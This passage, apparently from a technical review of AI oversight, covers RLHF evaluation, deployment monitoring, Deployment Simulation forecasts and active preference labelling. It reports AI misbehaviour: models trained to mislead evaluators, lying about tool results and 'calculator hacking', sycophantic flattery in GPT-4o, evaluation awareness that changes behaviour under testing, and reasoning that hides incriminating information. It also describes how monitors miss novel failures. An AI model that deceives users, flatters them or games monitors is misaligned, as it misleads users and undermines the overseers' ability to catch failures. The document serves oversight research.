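In the first row, the chance that an evaluator recognised a wrong answer fell from 59% to 35%. RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the cause, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Those programs contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

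Later work casts doubt on the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code for the reading task and found that it cut the stories so short that the policy lacked the information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the story, so training could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it against the story.

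Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but left out the text that was missing in the original, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues told them that the limits were deliberate and reflected realistic human evaluation.

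People approved more wrong answers from the trained models, so the study still shows how far people's ability to recognize errors can fall when the training signal comes from a judge who can't check the facts. It is much weaker evidence that RLHF has this effect when the judge has the relevant information. Labellers who have a few minutes to check a long technical answer may be closer to the judge who can't check the facts.

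### When both factors fall

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 outputs before a period of training and another 10,000 after. Training halves the failure rate in actual use, but the sample also narrows until failures are ten times rarer in it than in use. Reviewers' recognition rate falls by as much as it did in the mammogram study.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in use | 1% | 0.5% |
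| Failure rate in the sample | 1% | 0.05% |
| Failures sampled | 100 | 5 |
| Chance of recognising one | 88% | 70% |
| Failures detected, on average | 88 | 3.5 |

Detected failures fall by 96%, while the failures users encounter fall by only half. Anyone who treated the detected share as the failure rate in use would estimate 0.035%, about one fourteenth of the true rate. Coverage accounts for a factor of 10 in that error, and failures that reviewers see but don't recognize account for a factor of 1.4. Even at the 27% detection rate for ultra-rare items, that second factor would be only 3.7. Recognition matters most for failures that reviewers almost never notice, because sampling more of them hardly helps.

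Overseers can estimate the second factor, the recognition rate, by planting failures. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted failures, the rate is about 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 81%. Dividing the 3.5 detected failures by 0.7 gives the 5 in the sample. The same correction raises the 3/n limit for 10,000 clean outputs from 0.03% to about 0.04%.

No such correction recovers the 50 failures that a sample as broad as actual use would have contained. The estimate also depends on the planted failures being as hard to spot as the real ones. Planting many failures makes them less rare in the queue, so reviewers may do better during the test than usual. Overseers can also plant only the kinds of failure they already know about.

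## What deployment monitoring sees and what it misses

A deployed model answers far more questions than labellers could read, including many that its developers never thought to ask. Monitoring those answers could reveal failures that have disappeared from the training sample. But an answer has to get through several filters before a person reads it, and each filter removes some kinds of failure more than others.

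### From a conversation to a reviewer

The first filter determines which conversations anyone can study. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, the version of ChatGPT sold to companies, the coding agent Codex, the API that other businesses use to build products on OpenAI's models, and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. If a model misreads contracts that users upload, no sample of the remaining conversations will contain the error.

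OpenAI watches some of the excluded traffic with automated monitors. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), these now cover all outside use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. But people review only a fraction of what the monitors process. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that rates the severity of internal coding agents' behaviour from 0 to 4, with people mainly reviewing the 3s and 4s.

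OpenAI tested this monitor on 21 real transcripts that people had rated 3, running it ten times on each, and it gave them at least a 3 in 97.6% of runs. To imitate a kind of failure that nobody had anticipated, the researchers then removed the description of each transcript's failure type from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of the severity-3 cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. People might therefore never read most cases of a new and serious kind of failure. OpenAI is developing extra stages that would promote unusual cases with lower ratings. Reading every lower-rated case would be a huge job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of that model in which over 200 times as many coding tasks received a 1 or 2 as received a 3.

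Users can report failures that a monitor overlooks, but only if they notice and mind them. Someone who gets a plausible but wrong drug dose from a model doesn't know there is anything to report, and someone who wanted help with a crime has no reason to complain about getting it. OpenAI tests new models on conversations that users flagged for factual errors, and warns that these are more error-prone than ordinary traffic. Flagged conversations are a good place to look for errors, but the number of reports is a poor guide to how often errors occur.

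A random sample doesn't depend on users noticing failures, but it seldom contains a rare one, for the reasons behind the 3/n rule. The sample then has to be graded, and Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking for this, with separate instructions for each kind of failure. It graded only the last answer in each conversation, so it could miss harm that builds up gradually without any single bad answer. To detect dishonesty, it also read the chain of thought of the model being graded, which is the reasoning that model writes out before answering. This works only while the reasoning shows what the model is doing, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there.

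Grading can also exaggerate failures. Software removes names and other identifying details before anyone analyses a conversation, and OpenAI suspects that this makes the grader mark some sound answers as fabricated.

### Outcomes that an earlier decision hides

When reviewers read only what a monitor flags, they learn how many of its alarms are false but not how many failures it misses. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in hiring, medical testing, financial auditing and content moderation.

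*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) analyses loan records from the German lender Kreditech that show how large the effect can be. Of 59,593 applications for small consumer loans, Kreditech accepted 39,579 and rejected 18,047. It granted the other 1,967 without scoring the applicants, and those borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as the accepted ones. If the unscored borrowers were typical applicants, an estimate based only on the accepted loans would have been about 59% of the real default rate among all applicants, and the rejected applicants would have defaulted about 3.2 times as often as the accepted ones. The scoring therefore did screen out riskier applicants on average, but Kreditech could confirm this only because it had lent to some people without scoring them.

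As with on-policy feedback, a lender finds out that it has overrated a group of applicants when they default, but if it underrates a group and stops lending to them, it sees no outcomes that would reveal the mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker that repeatedly publishes a model, observes outcomes only for the people it accepts, and then publishes another. It describes fitting the next model only to accepted cases as the naive solution.

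Testing a model on the same records doesn't reveal the gap, because the test measures error only among the people whom earlier decisions let through (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) found that guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants improved credit models only modestly. Correcting the evaluation helped more, raising profit by about 8% when lenders used it to decide how many applicants to accept.

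When an AI monitor screens answers, its flags determine which ones people review. Suppose a monitor reads a million answers and flags 100, of which reviewers confirm 80 as failures. If the unflagged answers contain 20 more failures, the monitor catches 80% of them all, but if they contain 2,000 more, it catches about 4%. Reviewers can't tell which is true from the 100 flagged answers, so they would also have to read some that the monitor passed.

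### Simulating a deployment before release

Random samples of real conversations avoid the dependence on flags, but a new model has no real conversations until its release. Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026, gets around this by borrowing conversations from the previous model. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations, keeping each conversation up to that message and discarding the rest.
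2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of failure that nobody has catalogued.
4. Measure how often each known kind of failure occurs, using fixed grading instructions. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The prompts are therefore as varied as recent traffic, apart from the exclusions described above, and the answers come from the model overseers want to know about.

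Williams and colleagues applied the method to four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging delusions, and nine involved behaviour such as lying about tool results.

They compared the forecasts with an existing test called Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts that had caused failures in earlier models. The test covers nine of the harmful-content categories, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of those cases, the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

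Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. All four models had zero failures on those prompts, so the test showed no change, while the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 answers to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Prompts that exposed failures in earlier models can stop being informative once models have learned to handle them.

The 92% is less useful to a developer than it sounds, because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 cases, simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

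Predicting the size of a rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared simulation with assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its overall score was no better (p = 0.66).

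| Failures per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Common failures weigh heavily in the overall score. The excellent forecast for lying about tools almost exactly offset the poor one for fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. Simulation was more useful where behaviour had changed. It predicted better than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine, where the old rates were already a good guess.

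The forecasting was fairly strict, since Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts in March 2026 and revised them in April, after improving the simulation but before looking at the outcomes. They later found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which had made the old rates look worse, and they report the corrected comparison.

But step 5 is possible only for models that OpenAI releases. If a forecast looked bad enough for the company to hold a model back, nobody would learn whether the forecast was right, so the accuracy figures have a selective labels problem too.

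### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the observed rate was 35.2. For a service that gives ten million answers a day, the forecast implies 170 cases a day, while the observed rate implies about 3,500. GPT-5.2's rate was 11, so the forecast suggested a large improvement when the rate had tripled.

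A forecast can fail because users ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the model's real working conditions. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prompts from its own deployment. The model and the kinds of prompt are the same as in real use, so any difference between the simulated and real answers comes from the simulation. The prompts account for any difference between the two simulations.

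Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the biggest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The old prompts can therefore explain at most a factor of about 2.5 in the calculator hacking error, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the simulation. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that they generated answers with different software from the system that serves users, a problem they have since fixed.

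This is good for coverage, because conversations with one model were a reasonable substitute for those its successor would have. But all four models belonged to the same series and did similar jobs. Williams and colleagues caution that the results don't show what would happen if a new model could do something quite different, since users would then bring it new kinds of request. Failure rates also often varied more from week to week with the same model than they typically did between releases. That might be a reason to use only the latest conversations, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during this period.

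Coding agents are harder to simulate because they may use tools hundreds of times in one task, changing files and contacting other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has a second language model generate the tools' responses. When another model was asked which of two versions of a task was real, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to networks.

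### How rare a failure the audit can find

The 20 categories cover only failures that somebody had already thought of, so Williams and colleagues also ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They found none and concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of answers.

This limit depends on two preregistered assumptions. One is that the search will find any new kind of failure that appears at least ten times. The other is that there are no more than ten new kinds, so a 5% chance of missing any of them allows a 0.5% chance of missing each one. A failure with a rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

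If the search needed 20 examples to detect a pattern, the limit would rise to about 0.005%. The only direct evidence of the search's sensitivity is that it found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, when Williams and colleagues applied it to a simulation of GPT-5.1.

Williams and colleagues suggest looking for much rarer failures by oversampling risky conversations, then correcting the estimates for the oversampling. They note that this won't help if old prompts never trigger the failure.

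### Whether the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. More test prompts can't fix this kind of coverage loss, because the model's behaviour changes when it suspects that it isn't talking to a real user.

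Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a test to another copy of the model | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning says that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

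*The figures for traditional tests in the second row are for alignment tests only.*

In the first row, the copy read each finished conversation and judged whether it was real. This shows what the model could work out if asked, which may be more than it considers while answering. Traditional tests were easy to spot because of their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations that looked like tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

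The match was worse for a more capable model doing more complicated work. In September 2026, OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original tasks. Several models had carried out the original tasks, so OpenAI puts more weight on a realism test like the one for tool responses, in which the judge picked Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time.

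Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour on those tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Evaluation awareness doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Astra still had about 57% fewer flags after OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned a test. But this filter would miss any tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested Astra on scenarios designed to tempt it and found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41–51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in these scenarios were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

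### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the chats. Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 of these conversations at random, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last answer in each, and compared the failure rates in the new answers with those in real use.

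Although the WildChat conversations were two to three years old, estimates based on them were usually within a factor of about three of the real rates. Williams and colleagues report that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at close to the real rate. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would fail less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

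Sheahan and Carroll estimate that errors were about 37 times as large in six categories related to agents and tools as in the rest. Larger errors in these categories are unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the conversations contained no more than two user messages. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The finding that errors were larger in these six is therefore more reliable than the figure of 37.

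Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either, and without it, an answer that hides the model's doubts looks much like one from a model that had none. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the chain of thought from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often an OpenAI model found something wrong with their answers to WildChat prompts. For the 11 models with comparable results, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented conversations to provoke rare and serious misconduct. The rankings may agree because ordinary chats reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. Or they may agree because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary failures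 too, in which case the agreement is no evidence about rare ones. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release began on a Thursday. By Sunday, early use had made the problem clear, so OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

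Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users.

The trial missed the sycophancy partly because it measured something close to what the update had trained the model to produce. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The trial then judged the new model partly by the same kind of ratings. Flattery that earned approval in training would earn it again in the trial, so a larger trial would only have made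 the company more confident. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

Deployment monitoring caught this problem quickly because the change affected the model's general manner and was visible in a great many conversations. If the model had flattered only people in the middle of a manic episode, the problem would have taken far longer to find. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over concerns like those of its expert testers, even when the measurements look good.

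## Choosing which outputs people label during training

Monitoring catches failures only after users encounter them. Developers can look for some failures earlier, while labels can still correct the reward model, by changing which outputs people compare during training.

### Random pairs from the current policy

Choosing random pairs of the current policy's answers for people to compare, as in the basic training loop, takes no work beyond generating the answers. The share of failures in such a sample is also a fair estimate of the policy's failure rate on those prompts, because no algorithm has favoured some outputs over others.

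Labels become less informative as the policy narrows. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, the trained policy gives the first kind 92.6% of the time. As a result, only about one pair in seven compares answers of different kinds, and only one in 350 includes the third kind. Most labels then record a preference between two similar answers that people already like.

### Pairs chosen for uncertainty

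In active preference selection, developers start with more pairs of outputs than people could label, and an algorithm picks the pairs whose labels should improve the reward model most. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe two common ways to pick them. One is to train several reward models and choose the pair on which their predictions vary most. The other is to choose the pair with the highest information gain, which is the uncertainty of the models' average prediction minus the average uncertainty of their individual predictions.

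Suppose one reward model predicts a 90% chance that people will prefer answer A to answer B, and another predicts 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has 1 bit of uncertainty, but each model's own prediction has only 0.47 bits, so a label should provide about 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. If both models predicted 50%, the average would be the same, but the information gain would be zero because their predictions are identical. An algorithm that selected pairs whose average prediction was near 50% would treat these two cases alike.

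These calculations require several plausible reward models, and training each one separately takes a lot of computation. Zhou and Biyik's own method tracks uncertainty along a small number of directions in which the network's weights can change, and updates it after every label. They report that on control tasks it needed no more labels than the alternatives and ran much faster.

Uncertainty sampling can also concentrate the labels on a small part of the data. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, built an artificial set of 100 pairs, of which 40 were close calls that all tested the same combination of features. Uncertainty sampling kept choosing from those 40, much as the learner in the four-group example kept choosing from group C. It left the model uncertain about many of the 60 easy pairs and did worse than every other method in the test.

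Zhao and Jun's alternative ranks pairs for labeling by the uncertainty of each pair's score gap minus the size of the estimated gap. It stops requesting labels for a pair once the model is confident which answer is better. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a true gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. A method that reduces uncertainty evenly needs on the order of 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels to order every pair correctly. Zhao and Jun's method needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

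The drawback for oversight is that this rule stops selecting a pair for labeling once the reward model ranks the two outputs correctly, even if the gap between their scores is badly wrong. In the earlier example, the reward model already ranked the dangerous advice below the usual answer, so the rule would soon stop selecting that pair and leave the 9-point error uncorrected.

### Why tests of active selection disagree

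The most direct test of active selection in online training found little benefit. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. AI judges, ranging from a small DeBERTa reward model to GPT-5, supplied the labels in place of people. The active method kept the prompts on which the policy's output was most uncertain, then chose the pairs of responses with the largest gap in the policy's implied scores.

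Random selection had the higher average win rate against the starting model in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. These five show the range:

| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
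| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.33 | −2.07 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

*Benchmark change is the change in average accuracy on seven standard tests, in percentage points. Most figures are averages of three runs.*

Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active method, about 20 times the 9 seconds it took with random selection. Oh et al. suggest that a modern model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to train it well.

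The third row shows a policy winning almost every comparison while its general ability fell. In a more extreme case, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from about 200 characters until, by step 500 of training, all 16 sampled answers were empty. Beaver, the safety reward model used as the judge, still rated them above the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time. Any person reading those samples would have caught the problem at once. Choosing different pairs could not have helped much, because the judge that labelled them caused the error.

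Active selection seemed to prevent collapses for Gemma-2B on harmlessness, with both Beaver and DeBERTa as judges. Oh and colleagues conclude that it may steady training in fragile settings, but the evidence is weak. An average loss of 9.55 points with a standard deviation of 15.9 is about what would result if one run out of three had lost nearly 30 points. In the last row of the table, active selection collapsed instead, and on the same task with another judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both methods.

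Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got much better results from active selection. They had 30 openly available models answer each prompt, used a set of reward models to estimate each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, and chose one pair of answers per prompt for an AI judge to label. They used each finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, to train a new reward model.

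| Selection rule | Gain in the policy's benchmark average | Gain in the reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best against worst, by sampled scores (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Always the same small and large Qwen models | 13.7 | 10.0 |

*Gains are in percentage points over the starting model. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 for policies and 2 for reward models as noise.*

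Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen with DeltaUCB or DRTS produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on a full dataset without active selection.

The two studies agree more than their main results suggest. In Melikidze and colleagues' test, choosing the most uncertain pairs also produced a worse policy than choosing at random. Choosing pairs with large gaps in quality worked. The active method that Oh and colleagues tested also looked for large gaps, but only among answers from one small policy, where the gaps are far smaller than in a pool of 30 models of very different sizes. Melikidze and colleagues also built each dataset before training the policy, so their results provide little evidence about choosing among a policy's own answers as it changes.

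Zhao and Jun used a fixed set of pairs that people had already labelled for Anthropic. They turned the text into numbers with a frozen language model and trained only a simple scoring layer on top. With their selection method, the scoring layer predicted people's choices more accurately than with random selection or four other methods. It also tended to pick better answers from sets of eight, though some of those differences could be due to chance. They didn't train a policy, so the experiment had no policy outputs that could narrow in response to the labels.

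Whether an extra 172 seconds of computing per cycle is worth it depends on what a label costs. It is hard to justify when an AI judge provides labels almost for free, but it might be worth it if it saved an hour of a doctor's time. Melikidze and colleagues' savings are also in labels, since they generated and scored all 30 answers to every prompt in advance.

### Outputs from the reference model and other models

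Active selection can only choose among answers that some model has written. If the policy has almost stopped giving an answer, developers can still get it for labeling by sampling from the reference model or an earlier version of the policy. This requires a stored copy of the older model and the compute to run it, but no uncertainty estimates.

Consider the overrated bad output and the underrated good answer from the discussion of on-policy feedback, with β = 0.25. In 10,000 labelled outputs, people would on average see each of them this often:

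| Source of the 10,000 outputs | Overrated bad output | Underrated good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 160 | 0.0006 |
| Reference model | 0.001 | 100 |
| Half from each | 80 | 50 |

If people label outputs from only the policy or only the reference model, they can miss the other model's failures. An even mixture of the two gives every output at least half the probability it has under either model, so neither model's failure rate can be more than twice the mixture's. If people find no failures in n outputs from the mixture, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is at most 6/n for both models. Sampling all n outputs from one model would give a limit of 3/n for that model but no useful limit for the other. These limits apply only to the prompts that developers sampled.

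With the mixture, half the labels go to answers that the policy may never give again. Tang and colleagues found that training benefits most from outputs close to the policy's own. Old labels in the training set already preserve some earlier corrections, and the mixture is most useful for checking whether those old judgements were right.

Outputs from other models can include kinds of answers that neither the policy nor the reference model gives. But overseers may learn nothing about the policy from another model's failure. When a selection rule pairs the best of 30 models' answers with the worst, the rejected answer will often come from a weak model, and a much stronger policy might never make the same mistake.

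### Exploration bonuses

Developers can also change the training objective so that the policy itself tries answers whose quality the labels leave open. Two methods of this kind, exploratory preference optimisation and value-incentivised preference optimisation, add a term to the DPO loss, the quantity that training minimises:

new loss = DPO loss + α × average of log π(y|x),

where the average runs over answers y from a fixed source, such as the reference model, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Lowering that average lowers the loss, so the term takes probability away from the reference model's usual answers and leaves more for others.

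The reasoning behind the value-incentivised version is optimistic. Many reward functions may fit the labels about equally well, and the method leans towards one under which the best policy would score highest. For a given reward function, the best achievable value of the training objective is β log Z(x), as shown earlier. Since only score gaps matter, developers can fix the average score of the reference model's answers at zero. Averaging r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x) over those answers then gives

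β log Z(x) = −β × average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

The reference probabilities π₀ don't change during training, so raising the best achievable value amounts to lowering the average of log π(y|x), the added term.

This causes answers of uncertain quality to be overrated, an error that on-policy feedback corrects well. If an unfamiliar answer turns out to be good, the policy has found one it would otherwise have missed.

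The bonus helps much less with answers that training has already suppressed. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, the bonus changes each number at every step in proportion to π(y|x) − π₀(y|x). It therefore raises the numbers for answers that the policy gives more often than the reference model does and lowers them for answers it gives less often. In the example of three kinds of answer, the changes are proportional to +0.33, −0.28 and −0.05, so the third kind becomes rarer still unless people's comparisons counteract this. The same would happen to a good answer that labellers wrongly rejected early on.

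Kim and colleagues object that exploration methods often require complex and impractical objectives. This term is simple to calculate, but developers still have to choose a weight, α, that is large enough to have an effect but not so large that the term outweighs the labels.

### Comparisons designed before training

Kim and colleagues propose a sampler that draws half of its comparisons from the current policy and half from a distribution that developers calculate before training. The calculated distribution is a G-optimal design, a standard tool from experimental statistics for choosing examples to minimize the largest uncertainty in any prediction.

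If each of the three kinds of answer counts as a separate feature, the uncertainty of a kind's score relative to the sample's average is proportional to 1/p − 1, where p is that kind's share of the labelled answers. Under the trained policy, this figure is about 0.08 for the first kind and 708 for the third. Under the G-optimal design, each kind makes up a third of the answers, so the figure is 2 for all three. If half the answers come from the policy and half from the design, the third kind makes up about 17% of the sample and its figure is about 5.

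For many prompts and features, the procedure has four steps:

1. For each prompt, calculate the mix of answers that minimises the largest uncertainty. Comparisons reveal only gaps between answers to the same prompt, so the calculation measures each answer's features relative to that prompt's average.
2. Calculate how often to use each prompt, so that no answer to any prompt remains far more uncertain than the rest.
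3. Collect one batch of comparisons, half from this design and half from the reference model, and train the policy on them with DPO.
4. Collect a second batch, half from the design and half from the new policy, and train again.

The required batch size is on the order of dR²/ε², where d is the number of features, R is the maximum distance between the target and the starting weights, and ε is the permitted error. Poor coverage no longer increases the number of comparisons needed. With d = 10, R = 20 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 400,000 comparisons, whereas plain online training could need about 485 million in the worst case just to get started.

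The theorem measures error on the kinds of output that the target policy produces, so a mistake about a very rare failure barely affects the result. But the proof also limits the error on the designed half of the sample. Because of how the design spreads the comparisons, this limits the error in the score of every answer that the features can describe, however rare. An overseer would care more about this limit than about the one in the theorem.

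Developers could have specialists label the designed half in advance, since it doesn't depend on how training goes. But that half is hard to construct for a language model. The first step assumes a list of possible answers to every prompt, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether developers can avoid a separate calculation for each prompt. Their experiments did not include the hybrid sampler. The design also covers only differences that its features record. If the features capture tone and length but not whether a citation is real, the design will vary tone and length but do nothing to surface invented citations.

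### Judging behaviour that no policy has produced

An older method, ReQueST, goes further and constructs examples for people to judge. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, first trained a generative model of how an environment behaves, using exploration without human feedback. They then searched for imagined behaviour τ that maximised

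J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful a judgement would be, p is the behaviour's probability under the generative model, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. They used four versions of J, each of which sought a different kind of behaviour:

- behaviour on which several reward models disagreed;
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, to expose overrated actions;
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which a trained policy would avoid;
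- behaviour unlike anything already labelled.

A simulated user labeled each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and Reddy and colleagues retrained the reward models before searching again. The agent started acting on the learned rewards only after this process finished.

In one test of ReQueST, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final evaluation. The two comparison methods used labels only for what an agent did in the training environment. One of them sampled from a policy that maximised reward under the current reward model, much like on-policy feedback. Neither method identified any unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST classified every unsafe position correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

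Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that ordinary sampling would miss the trap, which makes the size of the advantage weak evidence about other tasks. Their image-recognition test also favored their method, because the generative model had already learned from images of all ten digits, although the user's labels initially covered only 5 to 9.

The search for low predicted rewards can find good answers that the reward model wrongly scores very low, so that people can judge them. It can do this even when the policy gives those answers so rarely that on-policy feedback is likely to miss them. The dangerous advice that scored only 1 point below the usual answer would be harder to find, because its score is neither especially high nor low. Only the searches for disagreement or novelty might find it.

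Unrealistic examples can be hard for people to judge, but the best weight on realism, λ, varied by task. In navigation, the search had to ignore realism altogether. Image recognition did best with a moderate λ, and a car-racing game did best when the search could show only behaviour that was possible under the generative model. For language models, too small a λ could produce text that no one can understand.

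*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena to supply data for the generative model, and one contractor spent another 10 hours rating clips produced by that model. The first 500 clips were generated from random actions, and the other 200 came from a search for clips with high or low predicted reward, 100 of each.

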